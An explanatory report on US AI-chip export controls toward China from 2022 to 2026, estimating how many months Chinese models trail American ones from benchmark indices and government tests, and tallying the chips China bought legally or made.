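# Chinese AI labs under US chip export controls: what they show about how much scarce computing power slows AI progress

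## The chips, the US rules and the Chinese labs

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, which companies use to train and run AI systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the US Commerce Department office that writes export controls, justified the first rule on military grounds, arguing that China was using advanced computing for weapons design, surveillance and faster battlefield decisions. Two years later the Bureau was more direct about AI itself. Its press release *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gave two main objectives, the first of which was to slow China's development of advanced AI that might change warfare.

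Yet Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones, even though the rules cover the chips on which most of the leading American labs trained. This gap, called the frontier lag, is the number of months between an American model reaching some level of capability and the first Chinese model doing so. Chinese labs may have kept up by training more efficiently, learning from American models, smuggling chips in, or renting computing power abroad. Or the shortage may hurt most when a company serves its users, in which case comparing the models would miss much of the damage. Which explanation is right also matters outside China, because proposals to slow AI by limiting computing power depend on how much scarcity slows progress, and the Chinese labs are the closest thing to a test of that.

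### What an AI chip does

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and nearly all the work of building or using it is multiplication and addition. An AI chip (or AI accelerator) such as Nvidia's H100 does many thousands of these calculations at once, far more than an ordinary processor.

Companies need the chips both to train models and to run them for users. In training, the developer feeds the model text, checks its guess at each next word against the real one, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the guesses a little better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Running the finished model for users is called serving, or inference. Each time a user asks a question, the model must run once for every word or piece of a word (a token) in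 its answer. A training run happens once per model, although the experiments leading up to it can also take a great deal of computing power. Serving takes more computing power as the number of users and the length of the answers grow, so a company can have enough chips to train a good model but too few to offer it widely. The computing power available for answering users is the company's serving capacity.

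How well a chip does either job depends on three speeds: the number of operations it can do per second; its memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which it can read data from the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside it; and the speed of its links to other chips. A maker can raise or cut each one separately.

A rough calculation shows why memory speed matters so much in serving models. To produce one token with a model of 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, a chip must read all 70 gigabytes and do about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion simple operations a second, enough for about 14,000 tokens, but it can read only 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, enough for about 48 tokens. Its arithmetic units would therefore be idle nearly all the time. Providers close much of this gap by answering many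 users together, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them, but the chip must also read separate working data for each conversation.

Links between chips matter most in training. A large run is spread over thousands of chips, each holding part of the model or the data, and the chips must exchange results at every step before continuing. If the links are slow, even fast chips sit idle. Engineers can reorganize the work so that the chips exchange less data, though this takes extra work, and Chinese engineers have had good reason to try it.

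Analysts add up chips of different kinds using the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of one H100. An 8-bit operation is a calculation on short, low-precision numbers, which are often precise enough for AI. The table gives the H100e of the Nvidia chips that come up repeatedly in the history of the controls, based on Nvidia's published peak figures.

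| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillion) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 2.0 | 600 | 0.32 |
| A800 | 624 | 2.0 | 400 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 900 | 1 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 400 | 1 |
| H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 900 | 0.15 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 900 | 1 |

The A800, H800 and H20 are export-compliant chips, which Nvidia weakened to meet the US limits at the time. The H100e column is a fair guide to how much arithmetic a stock of chips can do, but a poor guide to how many users it can serve. An H20 counts as less than a sixth of an H100, but it reads memory faster, so on the 70-billion-parameter model above it would generate 57 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 48 for an H100.

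### The rules from 2022 to 2026

| Date | What changed | What Chinese companies could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence requirement, with refusal as the default, for chips above both an arithmetic limit and a link-speed limit (A100, H100) | A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | End of the link-speed test, which brought in the A800 and H800 | H20, on sale from 2024 |
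| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and on more chipmaking tools | H20, with its memory already attached |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 and for chips that match its memory or link speed | Nvidia chips with slower memory and links; domestic chips, meaning those of Chinese designers such as Huawei |
| July 2025 | US promise of H20 licences | H20, with a licence (the first came in August) |
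| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | H200, with a licence; newer Nvidia chips stayed out of reach |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for chips in data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Smaller rentals; H200 and H20, with a licence |

Sales often stopped in a different month from the one in which a rule appeared. The chip limits of the first rule took effect on 21 October 2022, but Nvidia had already needed a licence to export its best chips for eight weeks. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* quotes the company's disclosure that the government imposed this requirement on the A100 and the forthcoming H100 on 26 August, effective immediately.

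The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both links of at least 600 gigabytes a second and a score of at least 4,800. The score, later known as total processing performance, is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, so 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second reach the limit exactly. The A100 just met both conditions, with 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Because a chip had to meet both, Nvidia could avoid the rule by cutting the links to 400 gigabytes a second. It sold the result in China as the A800, and later did the same to the H100 to make the H800, which kept all of the H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed and memory speed. For the first year, the controls reduced only the speed of the links between chips, which careful engineering can make up for better than slower arithmetic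 or memory.

The Bureau closed that gap on 17 October 2023. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), link speed no longer counts, and a chip needs a licence if it exceeds either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density, which is roughly the performance score divided by the chip's area. The density limit is meant to prevent workarounds, such as selling several small, dense chips to replace one large one. The Bureau also extended the licence requirement to the foreign branches and subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In a filing on the same day, Nvidia (2023) listed the A100, A800, H100 and H800 among the products affected, along with the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. The rule was due to take effect on 16 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the limits applied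 immediately to its data-center chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

Neither of the 2023 limits covered memory. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a score of about 2,400, half the limit, and faster memory than the H100. The chip is weak for training but good for serving, and it stayed legal for over a year.

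The package of 2 December 2024 targeted Chinese chipmakers more than Chinese chip buyers. It placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory for all of China. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists this change first. Chinese companies that design their own AI chips need this memory, and its leading makers are South Korean and American. The package also covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not export to without a licence. The Bureau gave companies until 31 December to comply with some of the controls.

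With the H20, the US government began restricting finished chips by memory speed. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that on 9 April 2025 the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 and any other chip with the same memory bandwidth, link speed or combination of the two, and that on 14 April it made the requirement indefinite. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on stock and orders it could no longer use. In July it announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and the first arrived in August. Sales under these licences came to about $60 million, compared with the $4.6 billion of H20 sales that Nvidia (2025) reported for the part of a single quarter before the April order. The licences therefore added little to the supply of chips that Chinese labs could train on.

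President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The rule followed on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score under 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The looser policy does not apply to Chinese companies' data centers outside China. The H200 scores more than three times the 2022 limit, though the chips that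 American labs use have also become much more powerful. In February 2026 the government licensed small quantities for particular customers, but Nvidia at first had no revenue from them.

Throughout this period, Chinese companies could also rent computing power in data centers outside China without importing anything. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security that a firm renting out computing power was not exporting a product and so fell outside the rules. The Bureau restricted this remote access in a rule announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated 15 November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nearly everything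 now known about Chinese models comes from the period before the rule, when their developers could rent computing power abroad. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration had also published the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing AI chips worldwide, but the Bureau declined to enforce it and has now rescinded it, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes.

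### The Chinese labs

Seven companies build most of the Chinese models that come up in comparisons with American ones. Three of them are large technology firms with cloud businesses, which rent out computing power from their data centers. Alibaba, best known for online shopping, makes the Qwen family and has released many Qwen models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, makes the models behind Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, but does not offer its strongest ones for download. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, develops a family called Hunyuan, and its chatbot Yuanbao also offers DeepSeek's models.

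The other four are startups. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, that had bought Nvidia chips before the controls began. Its open-weight models V3 and R1, released in December 2024 and January 2025, brought Chinese AI to the attention of people who had not followed it. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, began as an offshoot of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language models and a video generator, Hailuo.

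The two groups faced the shortage from different positions. The cloud companies had money from other businesses and large stocks of chips, but they also needed those chips for other work, such as recommending videos and products. Most startups own little hardware and rent it instead, often from the same cloud companies. The groups are not fully separate, because Alibaba and Tencent have invested in several of the startups.

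### Natural experiments

Economists would see this as a possible natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that exposes some groups and not others to a change, which lets the researcher estimate the change's effect. Suppose a city cancels the bus to its hill school (the treated group) and keeps the bus to its river school (the comparison group). Before the change, pupils at both schools arrived two minutes late on average. In the following months, the hill pupils average nine minutes late and the river pupils four. Something, perhaps the winter, has delayed the river pupils by two more minutes. If it delayed the hill pupils by the same amount, the lost bus accounts for the other five of their seven extra minutes.

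That sum depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the hill pupils if their bus had kept running. Nobody can observe it, so the river school stands in for it. Suppose that in the same month the city dug up the road outside the hill school. The roadworks are a confounder, meaning something other than the change under study that also affects the outcome and differs between the groups. Some of the five minutes is then due to the roadworks, and nobody can work out how much from the averages alone. If parents also start sharing cars, the five minutes measures the effect of losing the bus after families have adapted, which is smaller than it would otherwise have been. And if some pupils walk to the next street and catch a different bus, the hill school has lost less bus service than the city's timetable suggests.

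For the chip controls, Chinese labs are the treated group and American labs are the obvious comparison. The counterfactual is the set of models that Chinese labs would have built by now with free access to Nvidia's best products. More efficient training corresponds to the shared cars, and smuggled or rented chips correspond to the bus in the next street. The analogy fits poorly in other ways. American labs had more money and a head start before October 2022, for reasons unconnected with export rules. Chinese labs can also study an American model once it is public, or train on its answers, whereas pupils don't become punctual by watching the river pupils arrive.

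The controls may also have partly eased the shortage they created, by encouraging the growth of Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, long complained that they would encourage this growth, Fortune (2025) reported, though he had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. The controls affected labs differently depending on when and where they got their computing power. A lab that bought H800s in the summer of 2023 lost only link speed. A lab seeking new Nvidia chips in May 2025 could not buy even an H20 without a licence, while a competitor renting H100s in Malaysia might hardly have been affected.

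## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most researchers who treat the chip controls as a natural experiment use the frontier lag, the number of months Chinese models trail American ones, as the outcome. Their 2026 estimates range from under two months to ten, and much of that spread comes from how they convert test scores into months.

### From test scores to months

Researchers start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. One benchmark is rarely enough, because weak models fail nearly all of it and, a year or two later, stronger models pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The blogger scaling01 explains the method, which comes from school exams, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*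 (2026). Each model gets a number for its capability, and each benchmark gets one number for its difficulty and another for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the numbers that best predict the recorded scores. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

A Chinese model's lag is the time between its release and the release of the first American model that matched or beat its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's data. The first American model to score at least that much was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6 and came out on 5 March, 133 days (4.4 months) earlier. But American labs had probably passed 157.3 before March, since GPT-5.4 Pro is better than Kimi K3. Counting from the previous American record, which GPT-5.3 Codex set on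 5 February with 156.2, gives 5.3 months. That is too long, because Kimi K3 is better than GPT-5.3 Codex. A straight line through the American records passes 157.3 around 10 February, which gives a lag of 5.1 months.

All three figures start with a Chinese model and count back to when an American model first performed as well. A government worried about a particular American model wants to know how long a Chinese lab will take to match it, which is usually longer. By the same scores, Chinese labs needed seven months to pass OpenAI's o1, nine to pass o3, eight to pass GPT-5 and seven to pass GPT-5.2 Pro. By mid-August 2026 they had not matched GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. For that model, scaling01 projected a wait of about 11 months based on the overall Chinese trend, or nearly nine if the fastest Chinese labs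 keep up their pace.

### Seven months on average

For each day from 2023 to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculated how long it had been since the leading American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model to date, treating scores within one point as equal. American models topped the index throughout those years. The Chinese lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it.

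The institute has since published scores up to August 2026. The table shows the results of both ways of counting from the Kimi K3 example for each of the main Chinese record-holders on the day of its release.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Months since an American model first scored higher | Months since the American record it had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 125.3 | 14.8 (GPT-4) | 15.4 (LLaMA-65B) |
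| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.4 (o1-mini) | 6.2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 (o1) | 4.3 (o1-mini) |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 (o3) | 3.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 (o3) | 7.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 (GPT-5) | 7.6 (o3-pro) |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 6.4 (GPT-5 Pro) |
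| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 6.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 5.3 (GPT-5.3 Codex) |

Most of these figures are below the seven-month average because the lag is shortest on release day. It then grows by a day every day until another Chinese model sets a record. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model on the index was still Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag was 7.1 months. The next day Kimi K3 cut it to 4.4 months. Press coverage of the lag tends to appear just after such a release.

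The scores also leave some models out, including all of ByteDance's.

### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most detailed official estimate, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), is a lag of about eight months. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released on 24 April 2026, on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the nine were held-out tests, so the developer could not have trained on the questions. One was a non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own test of how well a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

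| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
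| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI combined the results with a simpler relative of Epoch AI's method. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI reported abilities on a scale like chess ratings, where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76 per cent chance and GPT-5.5 a 93 per cent chance. CAISI then rated 35 models on 16 benchmarks, drew one line through the American record scores and another through the Chinese ones, and found the Chinese line about eight months behind. In its tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro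 matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only about two months old. Both accounts can be honest, because V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 on public mathematics and science tests but falls 14 to 17 percentage points behind on the cyber test and the two held-out ones. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. It had found the same pattern in November 2025, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking. That model beat GPT-5 on the SMT 2025 mathematics contest, 93 per cent to 92, but scored 40 per cent to GPT-5's 73 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

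The eight-month estimate still has weak points. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, and outsiders cannot rerun PortBench. CAISI's formula assumes that one ability explains a model's results on every kind of task, which fits badly when a model matches Opus 4.6 in mathematics but is far behind it on puzzles. The estimate also depends on CAISI's choice to weight the five fields equally. The single cyber benchmark therefore counts as much as all three mathematics contests together, even though CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's score on it from a subset of the tasks.

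Epoch AI's index provides an independent check on CAISI's estimate of eight months. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2 points on the index, just under GPT-5, which puts it 8.5 months behind. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores 151.0, which puts it five months behind by the same method. CAISI's estimate looks right for DeepSeek but probably too long for China as a whole that spring.

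### Hacking skills

The American lead looks larger in cyber capabilities, which interest governments more than most. A week after Kimi K3's release, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a first joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best earlier open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine, while the strongest American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

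The institutes also gave the models a simulated company network to break into, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The institutes didn't convert these results into a lag in months. They tested the American models with safety filters off, and the public can't use those versions, whereas anyone can run Kimi K3 once its parameters are public. The gap between the Chinese and American models available to an ordinary attacker is therefore smaller than these scores suggest. Z.ai claimed in August that its newer GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on cyber tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China’s Surprising AI Leap*.

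### Why percentages look so small

Other widely quoted figures suggest that the gap has almost closed. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put it at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, was about 40 points behind. The points come from Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A 40-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That lead is real but modest, and it depends on the questions visitors happen to ask, many of which both models answer well. By the same measure, DeepSeek-R1 was only 0.4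 per cent behind o1 in February 2025, so the gap that Stanford described as nearly closed had grown since then.

The percentage gap is misleading because the zero of such a scale is arbitrary. When Kimi K3 came out, it was about 3 per cent behind the best American model on the ECI, Claude Fable 5, which had 162.5 points. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, no model would be better or worse, but the gap would become 8 per cent. The gap in months would not change.

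That is a reason to be cautious about similar claims. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts measured a gap of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent.

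Easy tests also make the gap look smaller. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Businessweek survey in which seven American and Chinese models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of them got everything working. They differed in price, at $11.91 for Kimi K3 and $48.99 for Fable 5, but the test showed little about which model could do harder work.

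### Eight points, but four months

Even on one index, measuring the gap in points and in months can give different results. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best models of any kind between January and May 2026. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is close to a comparison of the two countries. The open models were on average 8 points and four months behind. But the American frontier has moved at about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes 6.9 months, and even at 15 points a year it takes 6.4.

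Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. ECI scores are uncertain because each depends on which benchmarks the model has taken. To measure this uncertainty, the institute redrew its set of benchmark results at random many times and recalculated every score. It then counted an open model as level with an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the redraws, even if it scored lower in all the others.

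Kimi K2.6 shows how much this can matter. At its release on 20 April 2026 it scored lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so a strict comparison gives a lag of five months. If it beat Gemini 3 Pro, and the slightly better GPT-5.2 Pro from December, in one redraw out of 20, the lag would run only from the next American record, in February, and would fall to about two and a half months.

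When the institute required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining difference of under a month is probably due to the uneven pace of releases, because the frontier moves in jumps and the 14 points a year is an average. Six months is the better figure to compare with the others, because the 5 per cent rule resolves every doubt in the open model's favour. Under that rule, noisier benchmark data would shorten the lag even if no model had changed. The seven-month estimate for China used a smaller allowance of one point.

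### What the scores miss

Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, on purpose or by training on similar material. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind American ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese labs may be tuning their models to public benchmarks unintentionally. Epoch AI lists the same problem among the reasons its figures may understate the lag. There are few private tests, however, and they are not always fully secret. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used are officially "semi-private" because a limited number of outside parties may have seen them.

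The measured lag also depends on which public benchmark is used. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months for Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models. Agent work and short coding tasks make up 58 per cent of that index. Developers can train models for these skills, and Moonshot's own launch material consisted mostly of agent and vision tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

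An index can also rank only the models that outsiders can test. American companies sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons, which makes the measured frontier lower than the real one. Some Chinese models, including ByteDance's, are missing too, but the best-known strong models withheld from the public in 2026 were American.

The lag is also measured between release dates, not between the dates when labs finished training. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking came out 6.7 months after o3's release and 10.5 months after its announcement, though the version OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it released. If American labs spend longer on safety testing than Chinese labs do, as scaling01 suspects,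 release dates understate the American lead. scaling01 guesses that this adds about a month to the lead.

Tuning to tests, withheld models and slow releases mostly make the measured lag shorter than the true one. A measured lag of four or five months just after a Chinese release is consistent with an American technical lead of seven or eight months.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag jumps around with each release, so yearly averages are more informative than single readings. Under the strict rule, which counts the time since an American model first outscored the best Chinese one, the daily lag in Epoch AI's data averaged about 11 months in 2024, five in 2025 and six and a half in the first seven and a half months of 2026. Treating scores within a point as equal lowers the last two averages to about four and six months. Chinese labs clearly caught up a great deal between 2024 and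 early 2025, but since then the lag has not shrunk, and it has probably grown by a month or two.

The comparison of open and closed models supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and by four in early 2026. The 2025 figure for China depends a good deal on DeepSeek-R1, which came out five weeks after o1. Without that model, the rise in the lag would be smaller.

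In January 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), told a conference in Beijing that the gap might be widening. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported the remark but added that recent open-weight releases suggested otherwise. The scores supported Tang's view, since the best Chinese model at the time, DeepSeek-V3.2, was 8.6 points behind the American frontier, compared with a 3-point gap a year earlier. It was about nine months behind by the strict rule. Within weeks Kimi K2.5 had cut the lag to under six months. By June Tang was more confident. When Elon Musk predicted that China would match Claude Fable 5 in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

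People outside the labs have mostly described China as catching up. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this description has persisted even though evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones.

The measurements from autumn 2026 are less favourable to China than those from July. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in late November the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 points and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Kimi K3 ranked third in July, but the two rankings are not comparable because Artificial Analysis has since changed its benchmarks, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the new ones. The same article cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven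 months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In September Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, put open-weight models three to six months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. The "up to nine months" in the Tom's Hardware headline is a forecast of what tighter rules might do, and nobody has yet measured a general lag that long this autumn.

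## Chips China bought legally or made itself

What a lag of six or seven months shows about scarcity depends on how much computing power the Chinese labs had. Legal purchases and domestic production are the best-documented sources of that computing power, because many of the sellers publish accounts. The fullest count is in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It gives about 460,000 H100e of legal foreign chips and about 904,000 H100e of domestic ones. The rest of its national total is smuggled and rented chips.

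### Legal purchases, chip by chip

Each line of the count is the number of chips sold times the H100e per chip. For example, Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which at 0.15 H100e each comes to about 224,000 H100e.

| Chip | Main period of sale | Units | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 197,789 | 0.32 | 62,363 |
| AMD MI250X | Before October 2022 | 3,000 | 0.19 | 582 |
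| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 0.32 | 38,175 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,423 | 1 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 0.15 | 223,658 |
| AMD MI308X | From 2024 | 32,500 | 0.66 | 21,523 |
| Total | | 1,966,141 | | 462,724 |

These figures are estimates, and ChinaTalk gives a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e for the total. Most of that uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, so China's share is partly guesswork. The A800, H800 and H20 are easier to count because Nvidia made them for China. The Nvidia figures come from Epoch AI's chip-sales dataset, described in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* by You, Somala and Edelman, so Epoch AI's totals are not an independent check on ChinaTalk's.

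The MI308X line looks wrong. A chip worth 0.66 of an H100 would score about 10,500 on the US government's performance scale, more than twice the 4,800 limit in force since October 2023. A chip exactly at the limit would be worth 0.30 of an H100. The line should therefore be under 10,000 H100e, which lowers the total only slightly, by about 12,000.

The H20 accounts for three-quarters of the chips but less than half of the H100e, though that share understates its usefulness for serving users. The A100, A800 and H800, which matter most for large training runs, total 217,000 H100e. Chinese companies had bought nearly all of them by the end of 2023.

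### Buying before the rules closed

Buyers can keep the chips they have after a rule ends sales, so Chinese companies had good reason to order as many weakened chips as they could afford while each was still legal. In the one year the A800 and H800 were on sale, Chinese companies bought about 155,000 H100e of them, two and a half times what they had bought in A100s over the previous two years. Some of that was stockpiling, but demand for AI chips also rose everywhere after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the sales figures alone can't separate the two causes. Sales of the H20 stopped more abruptly. Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter after the April 2025 order, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes.

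The clearest case of stockpiling is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms accumulated about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, just before US controls on it took effect.

Because of these stocks, an export rule hurts Chinese labs some time after it takes effect. An H800 that a lab bought in the summer of 2023 could still train models in 2025. But a fixed stock matters less each year as American companies buy newer chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, about 50 times the total on the list of China's legal purchases.

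### The H200s in Hong Kong

The United States reopened the legal route in January 2026, when it began considering licences for the H200, which counts as one H100e. By May it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but this time China's government limited the supply.

In July Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should use Chinese chips first for serving, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. It cites two people familiar with the matter who put the stock of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The first deliveries came only in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case (James,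 *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping US-approved H200 chips to China (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). She gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before that (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

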